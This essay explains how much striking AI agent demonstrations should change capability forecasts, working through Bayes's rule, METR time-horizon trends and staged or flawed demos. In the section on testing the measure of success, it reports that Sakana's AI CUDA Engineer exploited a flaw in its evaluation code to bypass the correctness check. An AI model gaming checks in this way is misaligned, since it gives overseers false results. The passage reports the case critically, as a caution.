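# How much a striking AI agent demonstration should move capability forecasts

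## What a demonstration can be evidence for

A capability forecast estimates what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do now, what they will do reliably, and when people will use them widely. Some of the most conspicuous evidence for such forecasts comes from demonstrations, which are public showings or reports of an AI system completing a particular task that the presenters chose. Many recent demonstrations feature AI agents, language models that work through a long task by running programs, reading files and checking results. Forecasters disagree about how much a single demonstration should change their estimates. Researchers in machine translation were already having this disagreement by 1960.

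A recent case is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Over 11 days, a team of Claude agents wrote a proof close to his in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform for the run, counted 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

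### Four claims from one event

People who read such an announcement may come away with any of four claims:

1. The agents did this once.
2. Agents can do tasks like this reliably, succeeding consistently over repeated attempts and varied conditions.
3. People will soon depend on agents for such work.
4. AI in general is closer to a distant milestone, such as matching people at all intellectual work.

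There is very strong evidence that the agents produced a valid proof once. Lean accepted the finished proof, which rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's wording matches Mathlib's own statement of it. Almost nothing except a real proof would pass those checks. The claim that people contributed little rests on Anthropic's account, because the checks don't cover it.

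It is hard to judge reliability from a single success. A company could get one publishable proof from a system that finishes nine such projects in ten, or from a system that finishes one in ten. Measuring the success rate takes many attempts at tasks fixed in advance. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported such rates from OpenAI, another leading developer. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. (Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate.) OpenAI's figures do not measure formal proof, but they show how widely success can vary between related tasks in one field.

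Whether people will come to rely on agents for formal proofs depends partly on what a run costs, who needs the result, and what they would do without it. These factors have little to do with whether the proof is correct. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) from an internal research model. A finished proof is weak evidence about how many mathematicians or software firms would pay for such a run.

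The Fermat run gives the least support to forecasts of the distant milestone, general human ability. Formal proof is an easy-to-verify task because a computer can quickly check the result. Agents working in Lean can try an argument, see it fail and try again thousands of times without a human judge. Most intellectual work has no such checker, so the Fermat run is compatible with AI progress stalling well short of general human ability.

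### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, puts numbers on these differences. The prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a claim before the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

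The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster gave a 20% probability to the claim that agents can reliably formalise long published proofs. The prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that a demonstration like the Fermat run had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%, which is a large revision but still leaves the claim more likely false than true.

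Suppose the same forecaster gave 20% to AI matching people at all intellectual work by some chosen year. The Fermat run might have had a 50% chance of appearing if that forecast is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The ratio is then 1.25, which raises 20% to about 24%. For the bare claim that agents once completed the proof, the ratio could run into the thousands, because a false claim would almost never survive Lean's checks. These inputs are illustrative judgements, and reasonable people could differ over any of them. Whatever the inputs, impressiveness is not part of the formula, and an event that was equally improbable whether or not the claim is true leaves the odds unchanged.

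### The first-step fallacy

The case for a small ratio on distant milestones has a long history. In June 1952, when MIT hosted the first conference on machine translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own estimate, probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on the subject. By the end of 1958, four years after a much-publicised demonstration, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, and the year's research had cost about three million dollars. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, wrote that early progress had persuaded many sceptics that machine translation was "not just a wild idea", but had also given many researchers the illusion that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.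 An expert reader could often make good sense of the rough output, which made it easy to overlook how far it fell short of a professional's translation.

Bar-Hillel later argued more generally that getting a computer to do something a little, when it couldn't do it at all before, is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the thing well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted this remark in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and thought it too generous. Bar-Hillel had accused researchers of underestimating how much work remained. Dreyfus asked what reason they had to think their approach could reach the goal at all, since calling an achievement a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind would eventually get there. Two researchers had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree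 could claim progress toward the moon. He was still making the argument about first steps in 2012.

One of Dreyfus's examples seems odd next to the Fermat proof. In 1959, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved some elementary theorems. A year later, Gelernter wrote that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. More than a decade after the program, Dreyfus found no further progress in purely mechanical mathematics and knew of no more striking case of an early success that led to nothing further.

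Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, updated the objection for the age of neural networks. Admirers of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM in describing its Watson system, and commentators on the language model GPT-3 had all presented the latest success as a step, often the first, toward something much bigger. Mitchell thought all three assumed that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell identified common sense as the obstacle that breaks this continuum. Mitchell also warned against judging difficulty by human standards, since complex mathematics and chess have proved easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. The Fermat run is striking because so few people could do it, but if Mitchell is right, that is a poor guide to how close AI has come to general ability.

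The complaint also has a logical version. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that any inference from a success to the method behind it *affirms the consequent*, which is the error of reasoning from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". If the Claude agents understood number theory as Wiles does, they would finish the proof, but it does not follow from their finishing it that they understand number theory as he does. The complaint is correct about deduction, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. The finished proof still raises the probability of any explanation that made it more likely than rival explanations did. The size of the increase depends on how likely the proof was under those rivals, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

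### Proof of possibility

Some doubts about AI concern whether something can be done at all, and one success removes such a doubt for good. Bar-Hillel granted this in the remark about the wild idea. He also unintentionally gave a good example of such a doubt when he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His test sentence was "The box is in the pen". A human reader takes the pen to be an enclosure, because boxes are usually bigger than writing instruments. Bar-Hillel held that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and he called the idea of giving a machine the necessary encyclopedia of facts "chimerical".

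Bar-Hillel's doubts about machine translation held up for decades. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, checked his predictions after 35 years and knew of no estimate that gave machine translation more than 5% of the world market. Today's language models resolve the box-and-pen sentence without trouble, so he was eventually proved wrong about whether machines could do it. A forecaster in the 1950s who took the early programs as proof that machine translation was coming would have been right, but badly wrong if they had expected it within a normal career.

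Automated mathematics has followed the same course as translation. Papert (1968), at MIT, replied sharply to Dreyfus's attacks on AI in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, but for decades the slow progress of theorem-proving programs seemed to support Dreyfus. Gelernter's three years became more than sixty. Then, as Quanta Magazine reported, in the same month as the Fermat announcement, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI resolved the famous Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down.

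Dreyfus was closer to right than the outcome alone suggests. The systems that finally proved deep theorems are large neural networks, which owe little to the hand-written search rules of Gelernter's 1959 program. Dreyfus had allowed for this, writing that the field might face a discontinuity that called for entirely different techniques.

A demonstration that a capability is possible should move a forecast more when the forecaster had more doubt that it was possible. The probability that a capability arrives by a given date is the probability that it is possible with methods now in view, multiplied by the probability that it arrives by that date if it is possible. A forecaster who put these at 70% and 50% had an overall forecast of 35%. A demonstration that settles the question of possibility, and changes nothing else, raises it to 50%. A forecaster who was already 95% sure of the possibility,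 and gave the same 50% for timing, moves only from 47.5% to 50%. This is one reason two experts can reasonably differ in how much the same demonstration surprises them.

A demonstration also proves only a specific possibility. The Fermat run showed that agents could formalise a very long known proof, which leaves open whether machines can match general human intelligence. Some philosophers hold that they never will. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such machines are impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system they would have to reproduce, and it treats rising benchmark scores as an objection to answer. A reader wholly convinced by that argument has a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. A reader who gives the argument a 95% chance of being right has to update at least slightly if the ratio is above 1. These readers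 disagree about the prior, and no demonstration short of general human intelligence itself can settle that disagreement.

### What the fallacy charge establishes

Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course on language models, define the error as thinking that large recent progress makes still greater progress inevitable. They are right that it doesn't, but it is easy to slide from "not inevitable" to "not likely". Their own first example shows this risk. They mock the hope that language models cannot do mathematics yet but will get better at it. The models did get better, and within two years they were settling famous open problems.

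To conclude that a demonstration should not move a forecast at all, a critic has to show that the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the demonstration was just as probable if the approach is a dead end as if it isn't. That takes facts about the particular system. Dreyfus pointed out that the programs of the 1960s were special solutions to carefully picked problems, and that years passed without anyone extending them. For the Fermat run, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic used a general-purpose model, whereas Gelernter's program could do only geometry and Deep Blue only chess, and this favours a ratio above 1 even for distant milestones. But people had built the platform specifically for proving theorems, and Lean provided a check that few other jobs can offer. A ratio modestly above 1 seems fair for general human-level ability, with a much larger one for claims about formal mathematics.

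A careful forecaster first writes down what they already expected, then finds out how the presenters produced the demonstration and estimates how reliably the system works. They also look at what followed earlier demonstrations and judge which of them the new one resembles before calculating how much to change the forecast.

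## Write down what was already expected

The more confidently a forecaster expected agents to complete a proof like the Fermat one soon, the less they have to revise when it appears, because their forecasts already took it into account. Forecasters need a written record of what they expected, with probabilities and dates, because people tend to misremember their expectations once they know the outcome.

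### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes's rule limits how far expected news can move a belief. Before the evidence arrives, a forecaster can imagine the belief they would hold if it appeared and the belief they would hold if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they hold now. This property is *conservation of expected evidence*. For a claim H and a demonstration E:

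P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E appears) + P(no E) × P(H if E does not appear)

Suppose the claim is that agents can reliably complete week-long software projects, and a forecaster gives it 30%. They also see an 80% chance that some company will show an agent completing such a project this quarter, whether or not the claim is true in general. They expect that seeing it would lift their belief to 33%. The equation then fixes what they must think if the quarter passes without one:

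0.30 = 0.80 × 0.33 + 0.20 × x

The first product is 0.264. Subtracting it from 0.30 leaves 0.036, and dividing that by 0.20 gives x = 0.18. So seeing the demonstration raises the forecast by three percentage points, and not seeing it must lower the forecast by twelve.

The same equation limits how far a demonstration can raise belief. Belief cannot fall below zero, so even if the absence of a demonstration would refute the claim completely, its appearance could lift belief only to 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. Someone who in January gave the claim 30% and the demonstration 80%, then in March says the demonstration has raised their belief to 60%, either never really expected the demonstration or is overreacting to it. A forecaster who also began at 30% but gave the demonstration only a 10% chance can move further. If its absence would have lowered their belief to 28%, its appearance must raise it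 to 48%.

In practice people tend to apply only half of the rule, revising their forecasts after a demonstration but not after a quarter without one. Demonstrations make headlines, and if a forecaster revises only when there is news, the forecast will drift upwards however fast capabilities are actually improving. People seldom write up an absence, though *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) records that a possible jump to eight-hour software tasks had not arrived by August.

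### How METR measures a time horizon

To arrive at a figure like the 80% in that example, many forecasters of software agents start from a measure called the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took people a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

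For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, turning zero into one half. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

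A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Between those dates, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). In version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period was still seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

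The models soon became too capable for those tasks as well, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks for its 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

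Results were weaker on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed reporting by MIT Technology Review, described two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can therefore rely on the trend when a demonstration involves code that a test can check, but much less when it involves judgement.

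### Why a tenfold longer task can be on trend

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a year contains 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which multiply the horizon by about ten. Imagine that a company shows an agent finishing a ten-hour programming task one November and a hundred-hour task the next. The second demonstration may look like a leap, but it is what the trend predicted. How surprising it is depends heavily on which estimate of the trend the forecaster had written down:

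| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 23 months |
| METR, version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 14 months |
| METR, version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |

A forecaster still using the original seven-month figure would consider the hundred-hour task almost a year early, while one using the 89-day figure would consider it slightly late.

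Forecasters can also measure surprise in doublings. If the trend pointed to a horizon of 100 hours and careful measurement finds 200, the system is one doubling ahead. At the November rate, a doubling takes 3.6 months, so a forecaster who thinks the pace will otherwise stay the same should bring later milestones on that trend forward by only 3.6 months.

A single success calls for even more caution, because agents sometimes complete tasks much longer than their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so it also implies a 20% chance of success on tasks four to six times longer than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should therefore complete roughly one in five tasks of about 135 hours, so one success at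 that length does not show that the agent is ahead of the trend.

Some demonstrations can't be plotted on the graph. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The Fermat run falls between a single long task and a collection of short ones. Many of its intermediate theorems were probably short jobs that agents could do in parallel, but someone or something also had to plan how they fitted together. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspected that many large software projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, completing a very large project may require a much shorter horizon than its size suggests.

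### How far to trust the numbers

The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the November rate. The interval was so wide because the model had solved most of the tasks, which left few that could be used to measure its limit.

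The human times are uncertain as well. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of all 228 tasks lacked valid measured times. The times also depend on who is being timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a horizon is closer to the time a capable newcomer would need than to the time an experienced employee would need.

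*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

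The choice of tasks also affects the result. The changes in version 1.1 cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made recent progress look faster. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

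The trend may also not describe work outside such test sets. Agents did worse on tasks that Kwa and colleagues called "messier", such as those without clear feedback, although they improved on these at a similar rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster recent growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks in everyday work than the trend implies.

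A forecaster would therefore record a range. If the trend gives 100 hours, an estimate of 50 or 200 hours for a single new model is no surprise.

### Surprise against the trend and against a forecast

The same result can surprise one person because it departs from the trend and another only because it departs from their own prediction. The second kind of surprise may be better evidence about the forecaster than about AI.

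Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

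The result was a large surprise relative to her forecast but a small one relative to the trend. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. At the 89-day doubling time, this would have grown to between nine and ten hours by the release of Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. At the old seven-month doubling time, it would have grown to almost seven hours. Both figures lie inside the wide interval for Opus 4.6, so the new measurement provides little evidence for one trend over the other.

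Cotra knew the figure was noisy and drew on other evidence. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs were very precisely specified, and Cotra kept them separate from the more ordinary tasks in METR's set.

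The correction may have gone too far. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to Cotra's January median of 24 and far from 100. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would have given about 70 hours by late November, so either the new tasks are harder than the old ones of the same length or the February estimate was too high. A forecast of "100 hours" is difficult to score unless the forecaster also specifies the tasks.

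### How forecasters have done

Cotra expected too little at the start of the year, and so did many other forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

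Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. But it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

Forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents seem to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new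 ideas.

Todd traced his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast the midpoint between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When ability improves steadily, low scores tend to grow exponentially, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

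This record is a reason to revise a forecast before the next demonstration. By conservation of expected evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. A forecaster who has raised their estimates after each of the last five demonstrations, and expects to raise them again after the sixth, should raise them now, which will make the sixth less surprising.

The shift should be limited to the kind of forecast that went wrong. The clearest underestimates were of test scores, especially in mathematics and programming. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was looking too high. These forecasts also covered only a short period. Gelernter's three-year forecast for machine-proved number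 theory was too optimistic by more than half a century, and a forecaster who had corrected for the errors of the 1950s would have done well for a long time.

### The case for following the trend

Some forecasters conclude that demonstrations deserve almost no weight of their own. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quoted the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

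There is a good argument for starting from the time-horizon trend. A demonstration is one success that its presenters chose to show, whereas a time horizon also counts failures, on tasks that people attempted too. The trend's slope has held up when outsiders reanalysed it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar pattern on an unrelated set of machine-learning tasks, fitting a single smooth curve to results from June 2023 to February 2026, although it relied on language models to estimate the human times. Starting from the trend also guards against counting the same progress twice, since the model behind an impressive demonstration will usually appear on the graph within months, and a forecaster might otherwise revise once for the demonstration and again for the measurement. Todd would have done better in early 2025 by simply extending the recent trend.

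A trend can't show a change in kind until after the change has happened. When Kwa and colleagues published the seven-month figure, growth had probably already sped up. They noticed that o3 was above the trend line but wrote only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". METR's larger set of tasks provided stronger evidence of the acceleration in January 2026, about two years after the faster growth began.

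Rough arithmetic shows why this takes so long. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, new models take about nine months to reach 2.3 times the old trend. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so a single result that far above the trend could still be noise. Several releases in a row would answer the question sooner, because they share much of the same error.

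The same delay occurred in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. By the time the assessment was published, the speed-up was a year old. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless moved strongly towards earlier dates for the full automation of AI research, because AI was better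 at research and improving faster than he had realised.

A trend also covers only the kind of task it was measured on. Nobody could have predicted the Navier–Stokes result from a graph of software tasks, however accurate. A forecaster who doubted that language models could produce important new mathematics could therefore learn something from that result that was not in METR's measurements.

Forecasters who rely on trends can assign some probability, in advance, to the trend having already broken, and list events that would be hard to explain otherwise. A forecaster who listed "AI settles a Millennium Prize problem this year" in January 2026 had reason to revise in September, weeks before METR published its assessment.

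## Find out how the demonstration was produced

Forecasters who have listed the events that would surprise them still have to find out whether one has really happened. How presenters produced a demonstration mostly affects the chance of seeing the same thing if the claim is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a company releases a video of a car driving itself across a town, and a forecaster wants to judge whether the car can do this reliably. The forecaster might think the video 90% likely if it can. If the company filmed one unrehearsed trip, the video might be only 10% likely if the car can't do this reliably, which makes the video 9 times as likely if it can. If the company mapped the route, filmed as often as it liked and kept the best take, the video might be 60% likely even if the car is unreliable, and the ratio drops to 1.5. A forecaster who starts at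 20% ends at 69% in the first case and 27% in the second.

It makes sense to start with the recording itself, since a failure there can make further checks unnecessary.

### Check that the recording is real

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving on California streets. According to its caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared it as proof that the car could cross a town and find a parking space with "no human input at all", in a post that This Is Tucson reprinted.

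The public did not learn how Tesla had made the video until more than six years later, because of a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in July 2022, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. According to the Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), Tesla had staged the video to show abilities that the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in 3D beforehand, and drivers had taken control during test runs. Fortune (2023) reported that a car also hit a fence during those runs and that Tesla and Musk never mentioned it.

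Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016. Musk had reportedly told staff he would present it as a demonstration of what was possible, but The Drive pointed out that the caption was in the present tense. The video was weak evidence even of what was possible, because one good trip along a mapped route shows that engineers can get a car to drive that route, but not whether the same methods would work on streets nobody had prepared.

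On 6 December 2023, Google released a video that appeared to show its Gemini model watching a person draw and play games, and answering aloud in real time. A footnote disclosed only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The method came out about two days later, after Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked Google how it had made the video. Google told her, and later confirmed for the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, that it had done so by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". In one scene, a hand silently makes the signs for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. According to Google's write-up, the model received pictures of the three signs together, with a hint that they showed a game.

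Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and answers were real. She was right about the prompts and answers, so a forecaster may learn more by asking exactly what the system received and returned than by asking whether the video is fake. Naming a game from three pictures and a hint takes image recognition, which OpenAI's GPT-4 already had, whereas following a silent gesture in live video would have been new. The Decoder (2023) judged that Gemini had the underlying abilities and that they were no surprise.

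The staging was also a poor guide to how soon a real system could do what the demonstration appeared to show. Five months later, Google showed a prototype assistant, Project Astra, answering spoken questions about live video, in footage it said it had filmed in real time.

### Look for people behind the machine

A live event rules out editing but not hidden operators. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a show near Los Angeles. "Optimus is not a canned video," Musk told the audience, as quoted by PC Gamer. That night a guest, Robert Scoble, posted that a human was "remote assisting", according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. A voice from one of the robots told guests, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous," as Fortune (2025) recalled. Bloomberg then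 reported that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the conversations, although the robots walked without outside control (main points reprinted in Telecomlive's *Tesla’s optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*).

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes between robots that follow a preprogrammed routine, robots that a person operates remotely, and robots that act autonomously. A preprogrammed routine is evidence about motors and balance. Remote operation is also evidence about the body, such as whether the hands are good enough to pour a drink. Only autonomous action provides much evidence about AI. The Optimus show was therefore fair evidence that the robots could walk by themselves, some evidence about their hands, and almost none that a machine could tend a bar on its own.

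Human help for a software agent is harder to see. Someone might restart a stalled run, repair one file, or pick the best of several results, and none of this would show in the finished program. A forecaster therefore needs the presenters to state what people did, preferably with logs. A specific statement is more useful than a general one because a former employee or a leaked log could contradict it. Musk at least made a specific claim when he described a 2025 clip of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated".

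### Test the measure of success

Even a demonstration with no editing or hidden help can mislead if the system found a way to score well without doing the task. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites machine-learning code as CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard library, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported.

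Users on X tested the claim within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code. He added that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think. The same week, Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. A program could therefore run very fast without giving the right answer.

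A rough calculation would have justified suspicion from the start. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one in 20 new benchmarks has a serious flaw, and that one in five of those flaws would produce a gain as large as Sakana's. The chance of a false hundredfold gain is then 1%. If the chance of a real one is 0.1%, the false gain is ten times as likely, and the forecaster should wait for someone else to repeat the measurement.

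This problem especially affects tasks that are easy to verify, because an agent can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever scores best. If the checking program has a flaw, a more capable agent is more likely to find it. A forecaster should ask who wrote the check, whether the system could read or alter it, and whether anyone has repeated the result with their own code. The Fermat run does well on these questions, because the separate check of the theorem's wording would have caught agents proving an easier statement under the same name.

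### Try the product

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published an account of hundreds of agents working on one project at once. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the agents had built a web browser in one uninterrupted week. It had three million lines of code and, in his words, a "from-scratch" rendering engine, the part that draws web pages (Briefly, *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*). He also wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

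Cursor had put the code online, so other developers could try it. Two days later, the developer who runs emsh.cat (2026) reported that they could not find a single saved version that compiled cleanly, meaning that a computer could turn it into a working program without errors. Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, saw the project as proof that agents can produce broken software at scale. (Engineers had picked apart a video of the coding agent Devin in a similar way in 2024.)

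Cursor soon repaired the build and added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed the instructions on 19 January and got a browser window that displayed real pages legibly but with obvious glitches, so "kind of works" was about right by then.

The critic from emsh.cat then tried the job with a single agent. In three days they had a basic renderer that Willison (2026) called very solid. It took 20,000 lines of code, less than a hundredth of Cursor's three million. Cursor's agents had attempted more, including their own JavaScript engine, so the line counts are not a fair comparison of efficiency. But they do show that the size of Cursor's code was little guide to what was hard about the job.

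Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full browser mostly with AI. After the smaller project, he raised this to a production-grade browser built by a small team. A forecaster who had taken the failed builds as evidence that agents couldn't write browsers would have had to reverse that conclusion within two weeks. When a demonstration fails a check, forecasters should undo any revision they based on it. They should lower the forecast below where it started only if they have some evidence that the capability is missing.

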